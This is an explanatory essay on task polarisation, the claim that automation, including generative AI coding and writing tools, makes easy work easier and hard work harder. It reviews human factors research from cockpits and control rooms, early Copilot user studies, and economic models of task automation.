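# Task polarisation under AI assistance: how easy work gets easier, how hard work can get harder, and what might prevent it

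## What the claim says and where it comes from

Task polarisation is the claim that automation makes easy work easier but leaves hard work as hard or makes it harder. Researchers first described the pattern in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and have more recently applied it to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. If the claim is right, a worker can save a lot of time with an AI tool and still end up with a more demanding job.

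The version for generative AI comes from Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*. They wanted to explain why some people lose time with tools like GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, even though other studies report large gains. They give four causes. First, people move from producing work to evaluating it, and judging work they did not write takes a lot of attention. Second, the tool rearranges the workflow, so users must write prompts and adapt the output, and they lose the familiar order of steps and some of the feedback they relied on. Third, suggestions interrupt people mid-thought. Fourth, the tool makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, which they call "task-complexity polarization".

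Polarisation is connected to the other items on that list. Simkute and colleagues explain how a hard task could become harder by citing first evaluation, rearranged workflows and interruptions, then errors in the output and an excess of suggestions. They ran no experiment of their own, relying instead on older research into automation and on other people's user studies. Those studies were mostly of programmers in 2022 and 2023, whose tools were several generations behind those of late 2026.

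### Bainbridge's diagnosis

The underlying argument is four decades older. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, where a control system runs the equipment and a human operator stands by. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove the operator from the system, and will succeed wherever the task is simple enough to specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, regardless of whether people do them well or whether they make up a sensible job. Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and adds that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

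In an automated plant, the operator's remaining work is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the old manual job was, partly because manual skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, and a formerly experienced operator who now only watches may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the plant also fades. The operator also lacks a clear picture of what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act on an alarm at once can't do that. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Later in the paper, Bainbridge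 sums this up by saying that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts.

Bainbridge cites no source for that remark. She concludes it from her argument, and says only that the effect can occur. One of the few results in her paper that bears on it directly is Ephrath's finding, cited to a talk at a 1980 symposium, that a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. But she also reports that Ephrath and Young found manual control better for a single control loop, while an autopilot improved performance in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that aid is best used when workload is high. Her paper therefore describes a hazard in one way of designing automation.

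### From clumsy automation to task polarisation

The claim's other source is the aviation term "clumsy automation". Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, worried about the timing of pilots' workload for some years before he named the problem. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, argued that engineers should ask whether they should automate a cockpit function, not just whether they could. They also advised designers to keep peaks of task demand from becoming excessive. Simkute and colleagues cite this 1980 paper for the term, but Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, who worked in the same field only a few years later, credit it to Wiener's publications of 1988 and 1989. One of those is Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines.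 The pilots were enthusiastic about flying an advanced aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload.

Sarter and Woods define clumsy automation as automation that creates or worsens bottlenecks in busy and critical periods, while its benefits tend to come in routine periods when the crew has little to do. Cook, Woods and colleagues soon applied the term outside the cockpit. Their 1991 paper, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, used it for a new computer system in heart surgery operating rooms, where staff ended up changing both the system and their own tasks to fit the work.

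Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, offered a milder version of the claim at the same time, restating Bainbridge's irony as the observation that automatic equipment works best when the workload is light and helps least when the workload is highest. This version is milder because the equipment only fails to help at the worst moment, while Wiener's clumsy machine requires attention. Simkute and colleagues cover both in their definition, which is that automation fails to reduce the workload of demanding tasks and often makes those tasks harder. Showing that automation fails to reduce the workload takes much weaker evidence than showing that it makes the tasks harder.

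The meaning of "clumsy automation" also changed between cockpits and office software. Wiener's term was about when the work arrives. Lee and Seppelt's 2009 handbook chapter, *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describes it as easy tasks becoming easier and hard tasks harder. Simkute and colleagues adopt that wording but replace the name with one they consider more precise. In a cockpit the two descriptions nearly coincide, because preparing to land is both the difficult part of the flight and the hurried part. A lawyer with a difficult memo can often take another hour over it, or close the AI tool. Bainbridge ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Findings about pilots at peak workload therefore apply best to office work done under time pressure, and less surely to other office work.

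### Two readings of "harder"

Most discussion of the claim runs together two different things that "hard work gets harder" could mean.

One is a *composition effect*, in which the machine takes over the easy part of the job, so the person's remaining work is harder on average even though no single task has changed. Simkute and colleagues give an example from government, where Ida Lindgren found that automated decision-making often relieved officials of only the easy assignments and left them with the difficult ones. In programming, Barke, James and Polikarpova observed that the most successful Copilot users broke a problem into "microtasks" that the tool could complete. The programmers still had to break up the problem themselves, which was the demanding part.

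The other is *added effort*, where the same hard task takes a person more time or mental work with the machine than without it. Two early cases are Ephrath's operators, who made the decision and then also checked the computer's, and pilots who must reprogram a flight computer while they prepare to land. The mechanisms by which generative AI could add such effort need separate evidence.

Both readings already appear in Bainbridge, the first in the tasks left over after automation and the second in the difficult parts of the job that become more difficult. Simkute and colleagues combine them in a single sentence, saying that difficult tasks stay manual because easy ones are easier to automate, and that the difficult tasks come with extra monitoring and a more fragmented workflow. The composition effect is close to arithmetic, since any tool that speeds up only the easy work must raise the share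 of hard work in what remains. Added effort, however, is an empirical claim that could be false for a given tool, task or person.

Suppose a worker spends a 40-hour week on 40 easy tasks of 30 minutes each and 5 hard tasks of 4 hours each, so hard work takes half the time. An AI tool then cuts each easy task to 6 minutes but doesn't help with the hard ones. The easy tasks now take 4 hours instead of 20, so the whole load takes 24 hours and the share spent on hard work rises from 50% to 83%. If the employer fills the 16 free hours with more hard tasks, the worker does 9 a week instead of 5 and may well go home more tired, even though no task has become harder.

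In the case of added effort, the worker still has the original 5 hard tasks, but each takes 260 minutes instead of 240, perhaps because they try the tool, read its output and then have to correct it.

| | Without AI | AI, same tasks | AI, free hours refilled | AI, same tasks, hard ones slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy work | 20 h | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| Hard tasks done | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Time per hard task | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h 20 min |
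| Hard work | 20 h | 20 h | 36 h | 21 h 40 min |
| Total | 40 h | 24 h | 40 h | 25 h 40 min |
| Hard share of the total | 50% | 83% | 90% | 84% |

Added effort raises the share of hard work only from 83% to 84%, so it is very hard to tell the two readings apart by surveying people about whether their work has become more demanding. Detecting added effort requires comparing the same hard task with and without AI, and measuring strain as well as time, because a task can take the usual 240 minutes and still be more exhausting.

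Polarisation need not reduce productivity, although Simkute and colleagues discuss it under the heading of productivity loss. Even with the slower hard tasks, the worker in this example finishes the original week's load more than 14 hours early. Each hard task would have to take 7 hours and 12 minutes, 80% longer than before, to cancel out the time saved on the easy ones. That margin depends on the mix of work. A senior colleague might spend the same 40 hours on 8 easy tasks and 9 hard ones. If the tool had the same effect on each task, it would save this person 3 hours and 12 minutes on the easy tasks and add 3 hours to the hard ones, for a net gain of 12 minutes. People who already do mostly hard work have the least to gain and are the most exposed to added effort, if there is any.

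Over a period longer than a single week, the composition effect may itself produce added effort. Lee and Seppelt point out that an operator who no longer does the easy tasks brings less experience to the difficult ones and has a poorer sense of the context. If that holds for AI tools, the time per hard task could gradually rise from 240 minutes even if the tool's output has no faults.

The other complication is staffing. Lee and Seppelt describe ships on which automation lightened the work of open-ocean sailing, so owners cut the crews, which made the work in port harder. Cargo ships and tankers that once needed 30 to 40 people could run with as few as 8 to 12. An employer with five workers like the one in the example could make similar cuts. Their combined work now takes 120 hours a week, so three people could handle it, each with a little over eight hard tasks.

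### Job polarisation and skill gaps

Task polarisation can be confused with *job polarisation*, labour economists' term for the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs at the expense of those in the middle. Task polarisation is about the difficulty of tasks within one person's work, not the pay of jobs across an economy, and it doesn't imply that the middle shrinks. Either could happen without the other. In the invented week, for example, no jobs appear or disappear and no wages change.

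Task polarisation is also separate from the question of whether AI widens the gap between skilled and less skilled workers. Simkute and colleagues, citing Frey and Osborne, report that generative AI has been most effective for novice writers on easy assignments and for low-skilled customer service agents on entry-level tasks. They count this as evidence that easy tasks get easier, but it also suggests that the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows. A task that a company classes as entry-level may be quite hard for someone in their first month, so the tool may have helped novices with work that was hard for them.

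## How AI help could make hard work harder

The human factors case for task polarisation rests on six mechanisms. The first is that machines tend to take over the easy parts of a job, which makes the remaining work harder on average without making any single task harder. Four others would add effort to a task that was already hard: supervising the machine, finding faults in work one did not produce, coping with long outputs, and choosing among several suggestions. The sixth, breaking a problem into pieces that the tool can handle, involves some of both effects. The evidence for the six is uneven. Aviation researchers studied supervision for decades, while the evidence on long outputs and multiple suggestions comes mostly from a few user studies of early programming tools.

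### The easy parts go first

Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and users hand over the tasks they trust the tool to do. In the studies that Simkute and colleagues reviewed, programmers were most confident using AI for simple jobs such as boilerplate, which is repetitive, standard code. Some data analysts trusted it with error checking and report writing but not with the central analysis. Choi and Schwarcz, who studied legal analysis done with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, concluded that the model helped with simple analysis but had trouble with complex reasoning.

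In each case the person still does the hard part of the job. Most of these findings are about where people were willing to rely on the tool, and they would be equally true if the hard part had stayed as hard as before. Choi and Schwarcz also found that exam answers written with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues. This suggests that people did the difficult part of the exam worse, but it doesn't show that they had to work harder.

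### Supervising the machine

Anyone who hands part of a task to an AI takes on the extra work of instructing it and monitoring what it does. Simkute and colleagues cite research on vigilance that found sustained monitoring to be hard mental work.

People are also bad at monitoring. *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit* (Lee, 1989) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes without the crew noticing, although the instruments displayed the loss accurately throughout. Monitoring suffers most when people are already attending to something else. Wiener and Curry recount the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami in December 1972. While the crew was trying to work out why a landing gear light had not come on, the autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and they flew a working aircraft into the ground.

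In both cases, people failed to monitor, but neither case shows whether the crews worked harder than they would have in a simpler aircraft. The better evidence on that question concerns the flight management computer, which pilots must sometimes reprogram as they prepare to land.

### Late changes of route

Before leaving the gate, a pilot types the planned route into the flight management computer, and the autopilot can then fly it. Air traffic controllers often change the route later. A change during cruise causes little trouble because the crew has time to enter it. Near an airport, one pilot has to type in the change while the other flies, and neither is free to look out for other aircraft.

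*An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft* (Chandra, 1989), a master's thesis at MIT, reports a survey sent to 250 United Airlines pilots, of whom 46 replied. Their estimates of how many arrivals and departures involved at least one change of route centred on 20% to 30%. They also reported that workload was often high when they had to enter a change near the airport. One wrote that the computer "reduces the cruise workload, where you have lots of time anyhow", and increases it on departure and arrival. That is almost exactly Wiener's complaint about clumsy automation. United prohibited its pilots from reprogramming the computer below 10,000 feet, and Delta made a similar recommendation.

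Yet the same 46 pilots, on average, rated the computer as reducing their workload in every phase of flight except preparation on the ground, including the descent, the area around the airport and the final approach. About 82% preferred to fly automated aircraft. One respondent reconciled the two findings by rating workload in the area around the airport as lower if the crew had programmed the route ahead of time and higher if there were last-minute changes. If only a quarter of arrivals involve a late change, the average workload can fall even though those arrivals have become harder.

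Chandra then put six Boeing 757/767 pilots in a simulator to compare receiving a new route by voice, as text, or drawn on the map display. In the map version, the computer had already loaded the route, so the pilot only had to judge it and accept or reject it. This version did best overall, both in the time analysis and in the pilots' opinion. Six pilots is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a good part of the extra work came from retyping the route, a fault of one interface that designers can remove.

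Simkute and colleagues use the reprogramming example to show that automation raised pilots' workload when it was already high. The surveys support a weaker claim. *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener's summary of his own cockpit studies, reports that workload "may be increased or decreased" and that crews spend less time looking out of the window near airports. Wiener also thought the new cockpits demanded less physical work and much more planning, choosing and monitoring.

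In a larger survey a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward's *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* analysed 562 replies from Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline in 1998, out of 2,909 questionnaires. The pilots rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that automation does not reduce workload because there is more to monitor averaged 2.69, on the side of disagreement. The statement that a pilot may spend more time setting up and managing the automation than flying the same situation by hand averaged 3.17. That is close to neutral, but few pilots gave a neutral answer, and the answers split into two clear groups.

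Experience explains part of the disagreement. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to agree with the statement that automation does not reduce workload, while pilots with more total flying hours were more likely to agree. Captains, who had more total hours than first officers, also disagreed with the statement less strongly. The burden of supervision may shrink as people get used to a system. However, these pilots were more inclined than Wiener's, surveyed ten years earlier, to agree that setting up the automation could take longer than flying by hand. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that denser air traffic might have forced more reprogramming, or that the two airlines had different policies. Their survey, like Chandra's, collected opinions and did not measure workload.

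### Relief that did not carry over

Even if a machine does make one part of a job easier, the worker may be unable to use the saved effort on the hard parts. Simkute and colleagues cite as evidence *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), which tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulator. The controllers worked under "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed, and controllers intervene only if aircraft come too close to one another. They had a decision aid that identified aircraft on conflicting courses.

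In one of two experiments, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

According to Simkute and colleagues, the aid did not reduce the load of other demanding duties, such as communicating with pilots and handing aircraft over to other controllers. They suggest that either the aid freed too little mental capacity or the controllers could not redirect what it freed, but the experiment doesn't settle which is right. A better aid might solve the first problem, but if people can't redirect their attention, even a perfect aid would leave the other duties as hard as ever.

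Under either explanation, the other duties stayed as demanding as before. This supports the milder version of the claim, that automation fails to help with hard work, but the lower workload with a reliable aid counts against the stronger version. Simkute and colleagues also cite the second experiment as evidence that controllers detected conflicts better without unreliable automation, but Metzger and Parasuraman limit that finding to one conflict.

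In a later study, *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tracked controllers' eyes during their competence checks. They concluded that there may be a trade-off between time spent looking for conflicts and time spent examining the ones the tool presents. If so, a tool meant to save controllers' attention would use it up by flagging many harmless pairs of aircraft.

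Generative AI adds set-up work. In the studies that Simkute and colleagues reviewed, some programmers wrote and rewrote detailed comments to give Copilot more context, then spent time deleting them. Writers had to stop thinking about their story or argument to think about instructions for the system. People can limit this extra work by putting the tool aside, but then they lose its help. Physicians in one older study had learned to adjust their computerised monitors to suit the way they worked, but because adjusting them was an extra task, they avoided using the system when they were busiest, which was the worst time to go without its help.

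### The first Copilot studies

The rest of the case depends heavily on two studies of programmers. Both tested GitHub Copilot when it autocompleted code by predicting the next lines from the text around the cursor. It did not run or test the code or repair its own mistakes, so these results are best read as historical evidence.

In *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), 24 people completed programming tasks of different difficulty, with Copilot and with conventional autocomplete. Simkute and colleagues report that participants failed to finish more often with Copilot, and that those who did finish were no faster. The extra failures came in the medium and hard tasks. The bottleneck was checking whether the generated code was correct, which often led to long, fruitless debugging. Most participants still said they preferred Copilot, because it often gave them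 a useful starting point.

Of the early studies, this one comes closest to directly testing whether the tool adds effort, because it compared hard tasks with and without it. But 24 people is a small sample, and failure to finish measures performance rather than effort. Someone who gives up on a task may have worked harder than someone who completes it, or may have trusted a wrong suggestion and run out of time.

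Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers use Copilot and distinguished two ways of working. In "acceleration" the programmer already knows what to write and wants to write it faster. In "exploration" the programmer is starting something unfamiliar or trying to fix a bug. The study had no comparison group, so it can show how people got into difficulty but not whether they would have done better alone.

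### Judging work one did not produce

Someone who receives finished work has to reconstruct what its builder learned step by step about which parts are doubtful, and usually does so incompletely. Human factors researchers call the missing knowledge situational awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. People have less of it when they passively monitor work than when they do it themselves.

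Wiener and Curry describe the crash of a Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft with a device that detected a loss of engine power on take-off and automatically turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. Shortly after a take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered it on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew had seconds to interpret an action they had not taken. They misread it and shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

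The programmers in the Copilot studies had a much milder version of the same difficulty. They usually had some intuition about where a bug might be in their own code, but not in generated code, and some ended up restructuring the generated code or abandoning it. They also lost useful context. A programmer who searches Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, finds explanations and arguments about the alternatives next to the code, whereas Copilot supplied only the code. Simkute and colleagues compare this to paper mills, where automation moved operators into control rooms, away from the smells and sounds they had used to judge how the process was going.

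Checking AI output adds effort only if people do it, and many don't. Some programmers, especially novices, skimmed the generated code instead of evaluating it. Simkute and colleagues treat such overreliance as part of the same problem, and in the long run it may be, because someone has to find a missed bug eventually. But a person who accepts output without reading it closely is working less hard at the time. So the same mechanism can make a task more tiring for one person, while another finds it easier but gets a worse result.

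One objection is that editors, teachers and managers judge other people's work all day, and reading a report normally takes less time than writing one. Poor situational awareness makes each page or line of code harder to check than if the checker had written it, but the checker has also been spared the writing. The whole task becomes harder only if checking takes more effort than the AI saved.

### Longer outputs

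Supervision and poor situational awareness could burden easy tasks as well as hard ones. Polarisation requires a burden that grows with difficulty, and the length of the output is a good candidate. Hard programming problems usually need more code than easy ones, so a tool has to produce more code to help much with them.

Suppose that each line of generated code has a 1% chance of containing an error, independently of the other lines. A suggestion of n lines then has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of containing at least one error, which is about 5% for 5 lines and about 63% for 100 lines. Someone who accepts every suggestion will therefore rarely accept an error when the suggestions are 5 lines long, but usually will when they are 100 lines long.

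Errors in long outputs may also be harder to find. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, warned that AI tools can introduce "subtle, difficult-to-detect bugs" that a human programmer would not. An experienced programmer who looks for the usual human mistakes may therefore miss them. Some users also found it hard to tell whether a fault was theirs or the tool's.

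People facing a lot of code tend to take shortcuts. Copilot users scanned the mass of suggestions for keywords or structures they expected to see. That is a sensible way to reject obviously irrelevant suggestions, but it will rarely catch a subtle error in a long passage that otherwise looks right. Long suggestions also distracted programmers in acceleration, who felt compelled to read them and lost their train of thought even if they then rejected them. Experienced users eventually learned to dismiss long suggestions, and so gave up whatever help those contained.

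This mechanism adds effort, and of the six it fits the idea of polarisation best. It also depends heavily on the tool's quality. If the chance of an error were 0.01% per line instead of 1%, the 100-line suggestion would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. A person might still feel obliged to read all 100 lines, particularly if a mistake would be serious, but the debugging that hurt the early Copilot users would become rare.

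### Several suggestions at once

Someone who is stuck may ask for alternatives, and then has to understand and compare them. Weisz and colleagues found in 2022 that showing people several AI translations of a piece of code significantly raised their frustration and mental demand. Theirs is one of the few early studies that measured strain. Barke, James and Polikarpova's participants felt overwhelmed when they opened Copilot's multi-suggestion pane during exploration. The pane was separate from their code, so they had to keep the context in their heads while looking for differences between suggestions. One participant wished the tool would highlight the differences.

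This mechanism also adds effort, but it's probably the least important of the five that could. Users can close the pane, and designers can show one suggestion at a time or mark the differences. Simkute and colleagues also note that complex suggestions were more helpful during exploration than during acceleration. So the people most likely to feel overwhelmed by the suggestions also had the most to gain from them.

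### Breaking the problem up

Programmers have always had to decide what the parts of a large program are and how they fit together, so dividing a problem into "microtasks" for Copilot is mostly a composition effect. But Copilot also adds some effort, because a division that suits the problem may not suit the tool. The user has to guess how large a piece the tool can manage and how precisely to describe it, a difficulty that Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues called "fuzzy abstraction matching". The tool could produce plausible code from either a broad instruction or a very detailed one, with little indication of which it had handled correctly. Users have to learn its limits by trial and error, which someone working without AI doesn't need to do.

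The tool can also disrupt the order in which people think, so that they do the most demanding part of the job at the wrong time. In Barke, James and Polikarpova's study, long suggestions led some programmers to start writing code before they had worked out an overall design. Designers of manufactured parts had the reverse problem in a 2023 study by Gmeiner and colleagues. They were used to working out a design gradually, but the AI system required them to specify parameters in advance, so they had to think through the whole problem before exploring it.

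How long this mechanism lasts depends on how large a piece of work a tool can handle. The early Copilot could manage a few lines, so the user had to do nearly all the work of dividing up the task. A tool that could plan a whole project would leave the user much less dividing to do, but a much larger result to check.

### How far a cockpit resembles an office

Simkute and colleagues made no measurements of their own, so their argument depends on how closely the first generative AI tools resemble older automation. They acknowledge some of the uncertainty, for instance that the productivity gains from the new ways of adapting AI output "remain unknown". The comparison is plausible for several mechanisms, but we can't use it to estimate how large an effect is.

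Time pressure is still the most important difference, since most office work lacks it. Office work, such as a contract or a program, also stays the same from one day to the next, so its author can reread it, run a test or show it to a colleague.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that deadlines and volume put the same pressure on office workers as an approaching runway puts on a pilot. An accountant at the end of the tax year can't spend another hour on every file. Volume may matter more than deadlines, because the machine creates it. Simkute and colleagues give the example of stock traders who went from executing trades to monitoring automated ones. Their deadlines hadn't changed, but they couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched them at a more general level, and while they were interpreting what they saw, they missed more of the trades that followed. A worker who receives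 drafts faster than anyone could read them carefully is in a similar position.

This reply is more convincing where other people set the pace, as in a call centre or a hospital, than where workers can decide how much output to request. It also implies that the same AI tool should add more effort to hard tasks when people have less time or more output to review. Researchers could test this, but the early Copilot studies did not vary the time available or the amount of output to review.

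Supervising a machine is harder in an office than in a cockpit for other reasons too. Wiener found that cockpit automation was highly reliable and worked "as advertised". Generative AI, by contrast, can give different answers to the same request and make errors that look like competent work. Airlines also train their crews on each system and can forbid its use at risky points in a flight, as United did below 10,000 feet, whereas few offices have comparable rules about when not to use AI.

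Some of the six mechanisms depend more on time pressure than others. The workload of supervision depends largely on timing, but an unfamiliar error in a long document is hard to find even with a whole afternoon to look. The awareness and length mechanisms are therefore more serious for most office workers, although the evidence for them is newer, thinner and more closely tied to the tools of 2022.

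## The economic case that losing routine work helps people do the rest

Some economists accept that automation can leave people with a harder mix of tasks, but see this as a gain because routine work uses up hours that people could spend on the parts of a job where they matter most. David Autor of MIT, for example, argued in 2015 that when a machine makes some steps of a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, the steps that people still perform become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

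Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a bolder version in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans illustrates the remark with a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents. The lawyer has more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy, so the service gets better and cheaper, and demand for it may grow. Gans adds that lawyers might instead have less work, and firms would then need fewer of them.

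These arguments are mostly about output, pay and employment, not about how demanding the work is.

### Losing easy tasks and losing hard ones

Whether the remaining work gets harder depends on which tasks are automated. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks mostly lost their less expert tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that requires specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks mostly lost their more expert tasks, such as flagging items priced below a government support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

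| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks lost | Mostly less expert | Mostly more expert |
| US jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| US jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers nearly tripled.

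In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker can do any task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. When machines take over the easier tasks, workers concentrate on the expert ones and produce more, but fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. When machines take over the most expert tasks, less expert workers can enter the occupation, and their competition lowers pay.

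The example of inventory clerks shows that automation doesn't always remove the easiest parts of a job first. Comparing two prices is simple to program but may be among the more skilled things a clerk does, while moving boxes takes little training but is hard to automate. Bainbridge had already observed that designers leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks. The tasks left to inventory clerks were easier than their original job, which is the reverse of task polarisation.

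To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 US occupations in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary text and specific to a particular field. Proofreaders, for instance, no longer had to place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, which took little expertise, so the average expertise of their work rose. The average for dispatchers fell because they lost the highly expert task of rerouting telegraph circuits.

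Across the 303 occupations, relative pay tended to rise and employment to fall in those that lost inexpert tasks, while the opposite happened in those that lost expert tasks. Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. These calculations predicted the later changes in expertise and pay, which makes it less likely that changes in pay caused the changes in tasks.

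The wording score is a rough guide to how hard a job is. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists but earn less than half as much, and managers can score low because their job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Expertise is also different from effort. An experienced clerk may find a complicated reconciliation absorbing rather than tiring, and the study did not measure strain. Higher pay also does not show that a job has become better to do. Autor and Thompson quote Adam Smith's remark that coal miners earned more than blacksmiths, whose work was cleaner and less dangerous.

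The higher average pay of accounting clerks also doesn't count people who could do the bookkeeping but not the harder work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible cause of the job losses, which is that clerks became so productive that employers had no use for more of their output.

Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, find that automation displaces labour on some tasks while raising the returns to skill on the rest. Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add a possibility that contradicts polarisation more directly, which they call simplification. Technology lowers the skill a task requires, but people still do the task. Their model predicts that generative AI will raise average wages by 24% and substantially reduce inequality, with simplification accounting for all of the reduction in inequality. The forecast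 relies on language models' estimates of which tasks AI can augment, automate or simplify, so it can't show that hard tasks are getting easier.

### What freed time can do

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives the clearest account of how losing one task could improve another. Its title refers to Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring process, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the result, and an improvement in any task makes the others worth more.

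Suppose a lawyer works eight hours a day, four on reviewing documents and four on strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities, or 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over the review and does it at quality 4, the lawyer can spend all eight hours on strategy, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine does the review at only quality 2, output is 2 × 8 = 16, the same as before.

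At quality 3, the machine is worse at reviewing documents than the lawyer was, yet output still rises to 24. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the general case, in which a worker divides their time equally among n tasks and a machine takes k of them. Rearranging his formulas shows that output rises if the machine's quality, as a fraction of the worker's original quality, exceeds

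((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k).

For the lawyer, this is one half. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one needs to be only about 39% as good as the worker was. If it takes over nine, as in Amodei's remark, it must be about 77% as good, because nine machine-made parts could now spoil the result and only one human part can make up for them.

These numbers depend on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to hours. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a strategy probably doesn't produce one that is twice as good. If quality rises with the square root of the hours, a machine that matches the lawyer's reviewing raises output by 41% instead of doubling it, and the machine must reach 71% of the lawyer's reviewing quality to break even, up from 50%.

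Even with the generous assumption, the focus mechanism fits one reading of polarisation, a composition effect. The lawyer used to spend half the day on strategy and now spends all of it there, which is why output goes up. Gans and Goldfarb disagree with the human factors researchers mainly about whether the lawyer can use the extra four hours well.

### How firms might regroup the work

Task order makes no difference in either of these models. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a sequence of steps in which order matters. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. The AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the final result, an arrangement they call an AI chain.

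The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist defines the question, checks the report and presents it, but doesn't review the data or the analysis separately.

Each attempt at a chain costs the time needed to prompt the AI and check the final output. The worker repeats the attempt until every step succeeds, so the expected cost is that time divided by the chance that they all do. Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three steps:

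| | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps take less time by hand and only the third takes less with AI. Dividing the work that way takes 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three steps as a chain, only about one attempt in four succeeds, but each attempt takes 4 units of human time, so the expected total is 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the second step as well, although AI usually fails at it, because leaving it to a person would break the chain.

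So people may not even keep the tasks they do better than the machine. In this case the worker no longer does two of the steps and instead checks about four attempts on average, rejecting all but the last. That could be harder or easier than the old work, depending on what checking involves, but the model includes only the time checking takes.

Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. They leave out any extra effort for longer chains to keep the model simple, and argue that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking took less time than the added step would on its own. In their example, the time per attempt could rise from 4 units to about 9 before the chain took as long as the original arrangement.

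That is a comfortable margin, but the model also assumes that the worker recognises every failed attempt. Someone who didn't build the analysis is less likely to know where its weak points are, as early Copilot users found with generated code.

AI may also leave easy work to the worker if that work is scattered through the job. Demirer and colleagues give an example of a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm's cheapest option is to have the worker do every step by hand, including the two that AI could have done, at a cost of 28. When the two AI-friendly steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them, and the cost falls to about 24.

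Data on how people use AI fit the model's predictions. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps done by AI tend to occur in unbroken runs, and that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. These findings support the idea that people hand over runs of work, but they don't show whether the remaining work is more tiring.

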